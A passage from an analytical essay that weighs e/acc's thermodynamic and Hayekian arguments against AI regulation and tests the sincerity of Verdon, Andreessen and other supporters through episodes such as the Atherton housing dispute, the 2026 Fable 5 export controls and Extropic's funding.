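Verdon would also need to show that deregulation produces growth. He can't show this from thermodynamics, because licensed and unlicensed AI companies obey the same physical laws. He compared his thermodynamic principle to gravity, which we have to obey whether we believe in it or not. But if no law could slow civilisation's growth, the principle would need no political campaign, and regulation wouldn't threaten it. If a safety law can slow growth, then the physical tendency is weak enough for politics to overcome.

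Verdon's own view of forecasting further weakens the link between physics and deregulation. He refuses to estimate the probability that AI will kill everyone because society is chaotic, so small uncertainties now become huge ones later. This is a reasonable objection to precise estimates of doom, but it applies equally to confident predictions about how a particular law would affect civilisation's long-term growth. Verdon says the laws of physics are the only guide that remains reliable despite the chaos, but they contain nothing about AI regulation.

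### Fisher's theorem and two firms

The case for variety rests on Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, published in 1930. In its simplest version, a population contains several types, each with its own fixed growth rate m, and the average growth rate is M. A type's share of the population, p, changes at the rate p(m − M), so types that grow faster than average gain share and slower ones lose it. Multiplying this rate by m and adding up all the types gives the rate at which M changes, which is the average of m² minus M². This equals the variance in growth rates, a standard measure of how much they differ, so average growth rises at a rate equal to that variance.

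If two firms of equal size grow at 2% and 6% a year, their average growth is 4%. Each differs from the average by 0.02, so the variance is 0.02 squared, or 0.0004. Average growth therefore rises by 0.04 percentage points a year. After one year the faster firm has about 51% of the combined business, and average growth is 4.04%.

The theorem assumes that growth rates stay fixed, but in real populations they change. The geneticist George Price showed in 1972 that Fisher's full theorem covers only the part of the change that selection causes directly, with the environment held constant. Average fitness can fall if the environment gets worse, even when the population's own success caused the damage. In organisms that reproduce sexually, the theorem also counts only some of the differences that offspring inherit. Firms have no exact equivalent of inheritance, and a firm that grows quickly this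 year may not do so next year.

Fitness in the theorem means only growth. Suppose the faster firm grows at 6% because it dumps waste on its neighbours, which costs them 5% of the firm's size each year. Net of that harm, it adds only 1% a year, while its cleaner competitor adds 2%. Fisher's theorem still holds, and average growth still rises by 0.04 percentage points a year. But average net growth starts at 1.5% and falls by 0.01 points a year, because the more harmful firm keeps gaining share.

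Suppose the government makes the polluter pay for its waste. The polluter's growth drops to 1%, and the cleaner firm starts to gain on it. The variance in growth rates falls by a factor of 16, from 0.0004 to 0.000025. Jezos and bayeslord are right that regulation can suppress variance. But in this case the variance came from one firm's ability to make other people pay its costs, and society is better off without that variance.

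Selection also reduces variance without regulation. If the two firms keep their original growth rates, after a century the faster one has about 98% of the business, hardly any variance remains, and average growth almost stops rising. Someone who wanted to preserve variance might then ask the government to break up the dominant firm or stop it from buying its competitors. The same theorem could support antitrust law, which is a form of regulation. This argument should appeal to Verdon, who fears an AI cartel more than almost anything else. Some rules do protect large companies, as Andreessen says, but others may increase variety.

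Variety is also more useful when failures are small. When a restaurant poisons its customers and closes, others can learn from its mistake, but if one company's AI caused a worldwide catastrophe, there might be nobody left to learn. People who worry about such a catastrophe can accept everything Fisher proved about populations and still want to restrict the most dangerous experiments.

### A different policy from similar optimism

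Vitalik Buterin shares much of e/acc's optimism about technology and its fear of concentrated power, but he argues for a different position, which he calls defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. He wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, better air filtering, secure software and tools for checking whether information is true. A society with better defences has less need for a powerful government to keep it safe. He does not trust the market to choose these technologies by itself, because a company can often earn more from something that shifts risk onto other people.

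In January 2025 he went further and considered what to do if very powerful AI arrived soon. He wanted to start by making people legally liable for harm their AI systems cause. If that was not enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two, to give humanity time to prepare. Few e/acc supporters would accept that, but it would not violate the second law of thermodynamics.

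Verdon described d/acc to Fridman as a "fork" of e/acc, the programmers' term for a modified copy of existing software. He thought it was an attempt to find a middle ground between e/acc and AI safety. He also said the best balance between central control and decentralisation always lies somewhere in the middle, and that e/acc pushes in one direction because most people in Silicon Valley were pushing in the other. On that view, the right amount of regulation depends on circumstances, so people who accept the same physics can disagree about how much to regulate.

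### The Hayekian argument

E/acc has a much better argument against regulation that needs no physics. Friedrich Hayek set it out in 1945 in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. The knowledge that an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and much of it concerns particular places and moments, such as which machine is standing idle this week. No planner could collect it all before it went out of date. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, its price rises, and people all over the world use less of it without needing to know why tin became scarcer.

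The Notes make a version of this argument, saying that information decays as it moves up a hierarchy. Verdon gave Fridman the example of a company whose 10,000 employees all report directly to the chief executive. He thought even an AI chief executive would struggle to absorb so much information, predict what the company would do and control it. Companies use layers of managers instead, and each layer makes the decisions it knows most about.

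The argument is persuasive when applied to AI. In 2015 hardly anyone knew that language models would become useful for writing software, and a regulator who had to approve each use in advance would probably have approved the wrong ones. A licensing system also tends to favour whatever its designers already understand. Its advocates should explain how officials would learn what they needed to know and how they would correct their mistakes.

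However, prices only carry information about things that people pay for. The price of tin does not include the cost of a poisoned river unless somebody makes the mine pay for it. Hayek recognised this problem in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he noted that factory smoke affects people who do not own the factory. He also wrote that governments could ban poisonous substances or require precautions in their use without harming competition. He opposed central planning, in which officials decide what everyone should produce. A regulator who bans one dangerous practice needs to know far less than a planner who has to find the best use for every machine.

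Hayek's argument therefore favours some kinds of regulation over others. General rules that let companies decide how to comply need less central knowledge than detailed instructions. Liability is one such rule, and Verdon supports it. He told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and he expected customers to avoid unreliable products for that reason. But a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, so liability works less well for the worst disasters. Hayek's followers might also welcome rules that make AI companies publish what they know about their models' dangers, because such rules would spread knowledge.

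Some of e/acc's critics also ignore the physics and argue about the economics. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the movement's "blind faith in markets to guide technological development" as its most worrying feature. The paper objects that e/acc would leave twenty-first-century technology to an eighteenth-century economic system. The age of free markets is a poor reason to reject them, since Hayek's point about scattered knowledge is as true now as it was in 1945. The paper's stronger argument is that competition rewards AI companies for speed and profit even when these conflict with safety. That is a claim about costs that prices leave out, and evidence about how AI companies behave could support or refute it.

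### What the gap reveals about motive

Because the derivation fails, thermodynamics cannot justify e/acc's opposition to regulation. Supporters must have some other reason, but it need not be money. They may believe Hayek's argument or have worked at a company where the compliance department stopped interesting projects. Sincere people also make bad arguments. The astronomer Johannes Kepler was convinced that the five regular solids explained the spacing of the planets, and he had no commercial interest in the claim. A physicist who already likes free markets may likewise sincerely believe that thermodynamics supports them.

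A publicist might well have chosen Hayek's argument over physics, because it is easier to explain and has persuaded politicians for decades. Physics offers prestige and a sense that the outcome is inevitable, which may impress engineers, but Andreessen reached much the same policy with hardly any physics.

Verdon's policy views also need something besides physics. He told Fridman that systems work best at the edge between order and chaos, but nobody can work out from that how many AI rules would be too many. He has to judge that some other way, so his politics may have another source even if he fully believes the physics.

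## What supporters did when doctrine and profit conflicted

Supporters' actions can reveal more about their beliefs than their arguments do, but only when acting on e/acc would conflict with their self-interest. An investor who campaigns to stop American states from regulating AI could be motivated by belief or profit, whereas someone who gives up money for the doctrine is more likely to be sincere. Supporters also have different things to lose. Andreessen invests other people's money and has met presidents, Verdon runs a chip company, and many of the people behind anonymous accounts on X presumably own very little that an AI law would affect.

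### Apartments in Atherton

In April 2020 Andreessen published *It's Time to Build*, which blamed American cities, among others, for failing to build enough homes. A state mandate required Atherton, the very wealthy town south of San Francisco where he lived, to plan for 348 more homes by 2031, according to The Real Deal (2022). The town's plan included rezoning nine lots for 137 units of multifamily housing. In June 2022 Andreessen and his wife, Laura Arrillaga-Andreessen, emailed the town their "IMMENSE objection", Fortune (2022) reported, citing The Atlantic. They asked officials to remove every multifamily project from the plan, warning that the projects would "MASSIVELY decrease our home values" (quoted by Econlib).

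The town dropped the proposal, and by early 2023 it had removed nearly all multifamily zoning apart from one disputed site, according to Fortune (2023). Many of the Andreessens' neighbours had also objected.

Marc Andreessen and his wife both signed an email complaining about apartments near their home. Someone who lived by *It's Time to Build* would have welcomed the apartments or at least kept quiet, so the complaint looks more like an attempt to protect the value of their house. Postrel (2022), in *Marc Andreessen's Housing NIMBYism Is Losing Ground*, thought Andreessen's wife had probably written the email, because it used "I" and didn't sound like him. Still, his signature is fairly strong evidence that his enthusiasm for building gives way when the building is nearby. It is weaker evidence about e/acc, which he had not yet publicly embraced.

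The public comment is also poor evidence that Andreessen never believed his essay. If he had written the essay purely as advertising, he would have had good reason not to sign a comment that contradicted it, since a journalist might find the comment and embarrass him. The money at stake was also small for a billionaire. A better explanation is weakness of will, which means acting against one's own judgement of what is best. Many people sincerely want more housing but oppose it on their own street. Later that summer Andreessen published another post blaming cities for building too little, as Reason's *Marc Andreessen's High-Tech Fix for the Housing Crisis* points out, so the episode doesn't seem to have changed his general opinion.

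### Open models and shares in closed companies

E/acc favours open models, whose makers publish the weights (the numbers a model learned in training), and a16z has defended them for years. In 2023, a16z led a large funding round for Mistral, a French company known for open models. But it has also invested in OpenAI, as Techdirt notes, and OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed, so customers can use them but not download them.

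These investments don't contradict e/acc, which requires only that the law allow open models, not that every company release them. A fund manager also has a duty to earn money for the institutions whose savings he invests. a16z's defence of open models probably lowers the value of its OpenAI shares a little, since free alternatives make it harder to charge high prices. That would be a sacrifice if OpenAI were its only AI investment, but the firm also owns shares in many start-ups that would like cheaper models, and Andreessen has long sat on the board of Meta, which released open models of its own. An outsider would need to know the size of each stake to tell whether the firm's position costs it money overall.

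The conflict sharpened in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that cost less than a tenth as much to use as Anthropic's Fable 5, and American AI shares lost about $470 billion in three days. The legal scholar Zheng Ge describes the reaction in Huxiu's *4700亿美元蒸发后, 美国终于暴露封杀中国AI的真实算盘* (2026), an interview whose title refers to America's "real calculation" in blocking Chinese AI. Dean Ball, who had moved from advising the White House on AI to a strategy job at OpenAI, called open models "inherently decelerationist". He argued that they reduce the leading laboratories' profits, leaving less money to develop the next model. He expressed half-joking surprise that self-described accelerationists were cheering.

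Zheng takes Ball's remark as evidence that acceleration in Silicon Valley means faster returns on capital, not a faster spread of knowledge. But the remark suggests almost the opposite, because accelerationists who cared mainly about the leading laboratories' returns would have had no reason to cheer a model that threatened those laboratories. The cheering is still weak evidence of sincerity, since many people in technology gain from cheap models. Nearly 200 start-ups had warned the White House that a ban on Chinese open models would kill American companies like theirs. The reaction of an investor with most of his money in closed laboratories would be a much better test.

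The episode also exposed a disagreement within the doctrine. Ball was thinking about how fast the most advanced models improve. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied that open models may slow that improvement but speed up the spread of AI through the economy. E/acc's founders want both faster improvement and faster spread, and they never settled which matters more. An honest believer can therefore choose either, and may find the one that suits his investments more convincing.

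### Selling to the state

Max Read thought a16z's investments in defence companies contradicted the faith in free markets that Andreessen expressed in his manifesto. But Andreessen also wrote there that America and its allies should be strong, including militarily, and that this strength depends on technology. He objects to the state mainly as a regulator, so he can back companies that sell it weapons without contradicting himself. A strict follower of Hayek might still worry about officials directing so much money. Self-interest would also explain the investments, since an investor would mostly see the state as a large customer, but they conflict too little with Andreessen's stated views to show that he doesn't hold them.

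Government contracts conflict more with Verdon's "separation of AI and state". Yet Verdon told Hsu that Elon Musk's pitch to investors in SpaceX was "straight up e/acc gospel", although SpaceX depends heavily on contracts with NASA and the military. Verdon has no obvious financial reason to overlook this. He seems to object only to the state controlling AI companies or protecting them from competitors, and not to a company selling it rockets.

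### Tariffs, visas and chips

President Trump's tariffs and visa limits gave both believers in free markets and most technology investors reason to object. Tariffs let the government interfere with prices, visa limits keep out engineers, and the investors' companies buy foreign hardware and hire foreign staff. An investor who stayed quiet was therefore following neither e/acc nor the immediate interests of his companies.

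Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes an interview with Jason Calacanis, an entrepreneur and investor, by Tim Miller of The Bulwark. Miller asked how investors would have reacted if Kamala Harris had imposed an illegal tax on Silicon Valley companies and made chief executives plead for relief. He thought Trump had done something comparable with tariffs. Calacanis answered that businesses easily absorb tariffs below 15% and that business people like a president who makes deals. He said they were angry with the previous president "because Biden didn't return their calls", and that if they can get a meeting, they can explain which rules don't make sense to them.

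His account fits what Horowitz and Andreessen said on their podcast in July 2024 about why they were backing Trump. They complained that they had tried and failed to meet President Biden, and that the head of the securities regulator had ignored at least half a dozen requests to discuss cryptocurrency. Trump had spent three hours with them over dinner. Techdirt concludes that they wanted only access and power and never cared about policy. But they also discussed policy in that episode, including Trump's promise to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and people often seek access because they want to change a policy. Calacanis added that he was describing how others think, not his own beliefs. His remarks are useful evidence of his circle's habits, but they don't show what Andreessen privately thought about tariffs. Technology investors also lost less by staying silent than they might have,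 because in April 2025 the administration exempted computers, smartphones and chips from its broadest tariffs.

In July 2025 The Washington Post published messages Andreessen had sent to a group chat that included administration officials. He wrote that diversity programmes and immigration had together shut the children of Trump's voters out of universities and corporate jobs. That September, the administration introduced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The fee hurts a small start-up more than it hurts Google. It is also hard to reconcile with Andreessen's manifesto, in which he counts population growth as a source of prosperity and imagines a world of 50 billion people.

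In these private messages, Andreessen expresses a political grievance that is hard to reconcile with either his manifesto or his companies' need for engineers. Private messages can reveal insincerity, but these don't show that he secretly cares only about money. Philosophy and profit alone probably don't explain everything he does.

Controls on selling advanced chips to China are a less useful test. E/acc's founders want AI power spread widely, which is a reason to oppose the controls, and chip makers want the sales. American AI laboratories and their investors, however, may gain when Chinese rivals can't get chips. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as Trump's AI adviser and shared e/acc's dislike of AI regulation, strongly favoured looser controls, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. His position was consistent with e/acc, but the president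 also favoured selling more chips abroad, so Sacks risked little by taking it.

### Eighteen days without Fable

In June 2026 the government used export controls against an American AI model. Anthropic's Mythos model was very good at finding security flaws in software, and the company had offered it only to selected organisations. On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Two days later Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards.

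On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the latest version of Mythos, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't tell which of its customers were citizens, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the jailbreak the company had reviewed uncovered only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too.

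The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the order. In an account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter post *The Once And Future Fable #2*, a White House official said the administration had begged Anthropic "for hours" to cooperate. A person close to the company said officials had given it 90 minutes to take the models down and had provided no details of the threat.

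A recent executive order had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of AI, but critics quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) said the new export controls amounted to licensing. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of American companies at the government's request.

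The government's order clearly violated e/acc's principles, since it removed one of the world's best AI models from the market without a new law and with very little explanation. But many accelerationists disliked the company it targeted, partly because the company had asked for regulation. A consistent believer would have condemned the order anyway, while an investor in a competitor might have welcomed it, at least until the government targeted that competitor too.

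### Verdon's reaction

Verdon was recording his interview with Hsu that week. He said that Anthropic "kind of did this to themselves". He thought the company had helped to bring about a bad outcome by training a model for cyberattacks and worrying so much about what could go wrong, which applies his theory of hyperstition to a rival. He also treated the affair as proof that concentrated power is dangerous, and said there would have been nothing to argue about if OpenAI and Musk's xAI had owned models as strong as Mythos. He advised people to contribute to open-source projects or join other laboratories, but he didn't call on the government to withdraw the order.

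He described himself as "aligned with the current admin" and said its AI policy had been good so far and leaned towards deregulation. Yet in the same conversation he said governments were the last people he wanted in charge of AI. He proposed two new rights for Americans, modelled on the First and Second Amendments. One would protect "synthetic speech", meaning what AI systems produce, and the other would protect people's right to own the computers that run them. The order had just stopped millions of people from using an AI system, so by his own standards he should have opposed it.

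Commercial motives don't explain this leniency very well. Verdon makes chips, not language models, and a government that can switch off a model overnight is bad for anyone selling AI hardware. The order even applied to him, since he is a Canadian who is not yet an American citizen. He may have been reluctant to criticise the government deciding his application, though he freely criticised governments in general. His dislike of Anthropic and his sympathy for the administration are simpler explanations. He was also speaking within days of the order, before many of the facts were public, and he did say the pendulum might be swinging back towards regulation. His reaction is moderate evidence that he applies e/acc more strictly to opponents than to allies, but little evidence that he uses it to sell chips.

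### The investors' reactions

Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser for a seat on a presidential council, defended the order in public. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in an earlier issue of thezvi, Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable, and the company had refused. He thought Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety after telling everyone that Mythos was dangerous. He expected the government to lift the controls once the company dealt with the problem, which is roughly what happened. But he had earlier complained that Biden's much milder order "hamstrung American AI companies", according to Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*.

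Andreessen's position is harder to establish. Ball accused him of thinking that controls on American models are "based", internet slang for admirably bold, as long as they hit people he hates or companies he failed to invest in early, though Andreessen may never have put it that way. Coinlive carried a report that he responded to the order with a satirical post presenting the case for innovation and the case for regulation, without choosing between them. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* quotes his earlier, much less ambiguous warning that AI regulation would "impose tyranny" beyond anything the Communists and Fascists had imagined.

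At first his restraint suited his firm's financial interests, since a16z owned part of OpenAI, which could gain customers from Anthropic's trouble. It suited them less once the government restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Techdirt looked for public signs that Horowitz or Andreessen regretted supporting Trump and found none. A purely commercial explanation is still possible. The administration reportedly planned to exempt open models from its new system for testing AI, which would have helped some of a16z's other companies. The firm might also have lost more by quarrelling with the White House than by accepting a delay at OpenAI.

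Coalition politics explains the silence at least as well. Members of a political alliance put up with decisions they dislike to keep the ones they care about more. A sincere accelerationist could reason that the Democrats would regulate AI more heavily, that a public attack would end his access to the president, and that he could do more good by objecting in private. Transformer reports that Sacks had fought hard against the executive order that preceded the Fable affair, which is some evidence that he did this. But someone who only wanted to stay close to power would be just as quiet in public, so outsiders can rarely tell the two apart until participants publish their messages or memoirs.

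Some accelerationists may also have changed their minds. Transformer argues that opponents of regulation had assumed AI would never become powerful enough to threaten national security, and that Mythos proved this wrong. Horowitz had said in 2024 that the government should regulate things once they started happening, so he could have defended the order on those grounds. But people who change their minds because of new evidence usually say so, and they might be expected to think a little better of those who had warned them.

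### Did the industry get a "decel president"?

404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* treats all this as a disaster that accelerationists brought on themselves by supporting Trump to speed up AI development, which he then held back. That description fits June 2026 better than his whole record. His administration had relaxed its controls on selling chips to China, and it let Fable return in less than three weeks. Still, it intervened in AI when accelerationists had expected it to leave AI alone.

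Backing Trump in 2024 is weak evidence of a supporter's motives, because believers and profiteers could both have trusted his promises, and both would have been disappointed. What supporters did afterward is only slightly better evidence. Leaving the coalition would have been good evidence of conviction, because an investor who left would have lost influence in Washington. But we would expect both someone who only wanted influence and a believer who thought the alternative was worse to stay.

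### Those who objected

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has long opposed most AI regulation, stayed consistent by calling the order "truly outrageous". He wrote that many people would be tempted to say Anthropic had brought the order on itself by spending years inviting controls on advanced models, but he argued that they should judge it on its merits. Thierer isn't a leader of e/acc and has no venture fund to protect. But he disagrees with Anthropic about regulation as strongly as Andreessen does, so people could oppose the company's policy views and still criticize the order.

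A more surprising objection came from inside a16z. Mowshowitz, usually a severe critic of the firm's politics, credited its partner Martin Casado with speaking out against the government's action. Mowshowitz thought argument might have persuaded Casado, who had started out believing that any jailbreak of a cyberweapon was unacceptable. Casado had reasons to keep quiet, since his firm owned shares in Anthropic's biggest competitor and its founders had cultivated the president for two years. He may also have objected because he worried that the government would next switch off a model his firm had funded. Even so, he is the best example of an investor whose principles seem to have outweighed his dislike of a rival, and his objection is a reason not to assume that everyone at a16z agrees.

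Anonymous supporters had the least money at stake, and their reaction is the hardest to measure. Mowshowitz describes a flood of comments saying that Anthropic had asked for regulation and deserved what it got, but he doesn't say how many of the commenters belonged to e/acc. Those who did were celebrating state control that had also taken away a tool many of them had been using that week. They gained no money from it and, unlike Sacks, had no position in Washington to protect. Hostility towards Anthropic explains their pleasure better than financial interest or e/acc's thermodynamic doctrine does.

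## What founders and investors gained

Verdon was building a company while e/acc made him famous, so he stood to gain more from its spread than most of its supporters did. It is hard to say what e/acc, which began as a joke, earned him. He says he wrote the Notes at about the time he founded Extropic in 2022. Some of the start-up's first money came from a side business in NFTs, digital tokens that record who owns an item such as a picture. He started that business as an April Fools' joke while he worked at X, and continued it when it made real money.

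### Extropic's first investors

Extropic announced its $14.1 million seed round on 4 December 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Extropic raises $14.1M to build ‘physics-based computing’ hardware for generative AI* (2023). Forbes had reported the same sum three days earlier, in the article that identified Verdon as Beff Jezos, according to a summary on Best of AI. The investors had therefore backed him before the public knew who Jezos was. The Quantum Insider's *Extropic Announces $14.1 Million Seed Round, Building ‘Entropy Computer’ For Generative AI* (2023) reported that Steve Jang of Kindred Ventures, a firm known for backing Uber and Coinbase, led the round.

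Some investors may have known privately that Verdon was Jezos. The individual backers listed by TechPowerUp include Garry Tan and Balaji Srinivasan, both of whom Verdon counts among e/acc's adopters, and Amjad Masad, who had talked with Jezos in the early 2023 Twitter discussion. The list does not include Andreessen or a16z. Verdon recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the investors' warning before the Forbes article included the words "They've figured out everything." If he remembered correctly, they seem to have known there was a secret, though they may not have known it when they invested.

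Their shares also gave Tan and Srinivasan a small financial reason to make Jezos popular, since a famous founder finds it easier to hire and raise more money. Tan was calling him "brother" before the unmasking, according to Forbes' *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* (2023). But both men were already rich, and a stake from a seed round probably mattered little to them.

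The best available comparison is Normal Computing, another start-up founded in 2022 by people who had worked at Google and Alphabet. It also wants to build thermodynamic chips, but it has no famous philosophy. Normal raised about $8.5 million in its 2023 seed round, less than Extropic raised in its own, and e/acc might account for some of the difference. In March 2026 Normal raised another $50 million, bringing its total to more than $85 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Normal Computing raises $50M to tackle the soaring energy demands* (2026). That total is about six times Extropic's seed round, the only private round Extropic seems to have announced. *Normal Computing raises $50M from Samsung Catalyst* (Goldman, 2026) presented the company as an answer to the cost and power demands of AI chips, which is also Extropic's pitch. The businesses differ in that Normal also sells chip-design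 software, but investors were clearly willing to fund this kind of physics without an associated movement.

E/acc may have helped Extropic more with hiring. A start-up that keeps its product secret can't easily explain to engineers why they should join, but Jezos had tens of thousands of followers who already thought energy-efficient AI was a moral cause. He also talked about his company without naming it, calling it an "AI Manhattan Project" and joking that people who knew what he was building would try to ban it. The account therefore worked as an advertisement despite its anonymity, at least for anyone who could reach him privately. The Best of AI summary also describes Verdon using the persona to attract talent, investors and partnerships, though it is only a second-hand source.

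### The chips

An ordinary chip uses energy to hold each bit at 0 or 1 against the random jostling of electrons. Generative AI programs choose each word or pixel according to probabilities, so on these chips they need extra calculations to produce randomness. Extropic wants to use the jostling instead. Its circuits, called pbits, flip between 0 and 1 by themselves, and engineers can adjust how much time each one spends in either state. On the company's Z1 chip, each pbit influences the 16 others it connects to, so the network produces patterns with the probabilities that a programmer has chosen.

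Extropic's first prototype used superconductors, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI startup Extropic emerges from stealth with superconducting processors*. The company claimed at the time that its technology would be many orders of magnitude faster and more efficient than existing processors. It has since moved to ordinary silicon transistors, first in a prototype called X0 and then in Z1, which it describes as its first production-scale chip.

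In October 2025 Extropic's researchers published a paper estimating that their design could match a graphics processor on a simple image test with about 10,000 times less energy. They based the estimate on an analysis of the design because no such machine existed yet. Verdon uses the same figure when he hopes to get 10,000 times more intelligence from each watt. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026), published in September, reports smaller energy savings, of more than 100 times, but for "transformer-like" models, which are more relevant to the AI industry because they resemble the transformers behind today's chatbots. The chip runs these models by averaging many random flips to get ordinary numbers, and the company is exploring how to share the work with conventional processors.

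Splitting the work between Z1 and a conventional processor could shrink the savings. If half of a model's energy goes on calculations that Z1 can do 100 times more efficiently, and the rest stays the same, total energy use falls from 100 units to 50.5, a saving of only about half. Outsiders would need to measure the whole system running a model that people want to use, at the same quality. No independent laboratory seems to have published such a test. The chip's success will depend on results like these. E/acc can't change them, but it may affect how long investors and engineers are willing to wait.

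Verdon expects more than that from his ideas. During the interview with Hsu, he told Greer that people who fear AI had "spawned the current market cycle", because their vivid picture of human-level AI gave laboratory leaders a product to aim for. He thought the physics-first view would start the next cycle once the industry ran short of power for its graphics processors, though he admitted he was biased. If he is right that a philosophy can start an investment boom, e/acc could be worth far more to Extropic than any one funding round. Writers on AI risk did inspire several founders of the leading laboratories, which gives his claim some support. But investors put in most of the money after they had seen a working product in ChatGPT.

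### Public money

On 29 July 2026 the US Commerce Department announced letters of intent with seven semiconductor companies, worth $874 million in total. Extropic's share was up to $75 million, more than five times its seed round. According to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*, the department still had to review each company before making a final award. It would also receive a non-controlling minority stake in each. Extropic (2026) called its letter non-binding and said the money would help it connect Z1 chips into clusters and make a new version, Z1.5, at an American factory.

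Verdon had wanted a "separation of AI and state", and he had told Fridman that free markets find useful technologies much faster than central control does. Here he was offering the state a stake in his company, through a programme in which officials choose which technologies to fund. Extropic's announcement defended the arrangement by correctly pointing out that the government had been the first large customer for integrated circuits, but that example is hard to reconcile with his belief in free markets.

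The letter is the clearest case of Verdon's company gaining from something that, given his doctrine, we would expect him to oppose. However, a stake without control is less than the cartel he feared, and if he thinks his chips will raise civilisation's intelligence, he has a sincere reason to take money from anyone.

It also changes how we should read Verdon's interview with Hsu about six weeks before the announcement, in which he called himself aligned with the administration and blamed Anthropic for the order against Fable. Neither announcement gives the date negotiations began. If they were already under way, Verdon had a good commercial reason to go easy on the government that a chip maker would otherwise have lacked.

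E/acc probably did not win Extropic the letter by itself. The six other companies work on things like memory, packaging and counterfeit chip detection, and none is known for a philosophical movement. Verdon's fame and his friends in technology may have helped him get officials' attention, but the government had already decided to spend heavily on domestic chips.

The movement did supply some of the language. In the 2026 interview, Verdon told Greer's colleague Lei Huang that civilisation's total intelligence is the energy it captures multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt, and he called a higher total "the ultimate good". Extropic's announcement uses the same multiplication to measure "a nation's strength", which turns the moral goal into a reason for a national government to invest in a chip company.

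### Why a venture firm wants to be famous

Since money from one venture firm is worth the same as money from another, founders with several offers look at what else they would get, such as advice, introductions, help with hiring and a prestigious investor's name. In a 2004 paper, the management scholar David Hsu compared competing offers to the same start-ups. Founders were three times as likely to accept an offer from a firm with a high reputation, and such firms bought shares at a discount of 10% to 14%. If $10 million from an ordinary firm would buy 20% of a start-up, the same sum from a prestigious one might buy about 22%.

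Reputation in that study came from a firm's standing in the industry, so the result doesn't show that a manifesto works as well as a record of successful investments. In a survey of 885 venture capitalists by Paul Gompers and colleagues, published in 2020, only about a tenth of deals began with a start-up's managers approaching the firm. Most came through contacts or the firm's own searching, which suggests a limit to what publicity can do. A manifesto is therefore more likely to help when a firm has already found a founder and is trying to beat a rival's offer. Nobody seems to have measured how much podcasts and essays earn a venture firm this way.

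Horowitz and Andreessen built a16z for this competition. They modelled it partly on a Hollywood talent agency, with a large staff to help founders. In 2010 they made the experienced publicist Margit Wennmachers a partner. The firm opened an online magazine called Future in 2021 and closed it about a year and a half later. In 2025 it bought Erik Torenberg's podcast network and made him a partner. Publicity was central to the firm long before e/acc, and Andreessen would probably have written something like his manifesto for the firm even if e/acc had never existed.

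### Andreessen Horowitz's funds and holdings

In April 2024, six months after the manifesto, a16z announced $7.2 billion in new funds, when many venture firms were struggling to raise money. In January 2026 it announced about $15 billion more. At a typical management fee of 2%, $15 billion would bring in $300 million a year before any investment makes a profit. The American Dynamism funds, for defence and related companies, grew from $600 million in the first announcement to nearly $1.2 billion in the second. This growth is consistent with Max Read's view that the manifesto would appeal to defence founders, but military spending and interest in defence start-ups were rising anyway.

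General Catalyst's fundraising makes it harder to credit the manifesto for a16z's. Hemant Taneja, chief executive of General Catalyst, another large venture firm, campaigns for "responsible innovation", and in November 2023 the firm backed a set of voluntary commitments on responsible AI. Less than a year later it announced about $8 billion in new money, slightly more than a16z had raised that spring. Pension funds and endowments were evidently willing to finance firms with either philosophy. During the slump they gave much of their money to a few large, established firms, including a16z.

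The firm reissued its podcast episode on the manifesto eight days before it announced the $15 billion. Institutions usually commit their money well before such an announcement, so the episode can't have helped raise much of it. But it might have reminded founders what the firm stood for just as the firm had more to invest.

Most of a16z's gains from AI came from investing in the right companies. It bought shares in OpenAI in 2023, months before the manifesto, when investors valued the company at under $30 billion. By October 2025 they valued it at $500 billion. The firm also invested in Mistral, Musk's xAI, the coding company Replit, which Masad runs, and Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. ChatGPT's success and the investment rush that followed would have made many of these shares valuable even if no one had written about techno-capital.

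One of the firm's investments suggests that founders don't pay much attention to its philosophy. In September 2024 a16z helped finance Safe Superintelligence, whose co-founder Ilya Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman and wanted to build a very powerful AI safely. Less than a year earlier, Andreessen had listed existential risk as an enemy in his manifesto. Sutskever could have raised money almost anywhere, so he presumably didn't have to accept a16z's if the manifesto bothered him. He may have thought it irrelevant to a business decision, and a16z seems to have felt the same about his worries over safety.

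If e/acc did help a16z attract founders, they were probably young, less well known and already fond of the label. These founders are also the hardest for an outsider to count. A good test would be to ask founders who had offers from several firms why they chose a16z, and whether they had read the manifesto before deciding.

### Podcasts, parties and tokens

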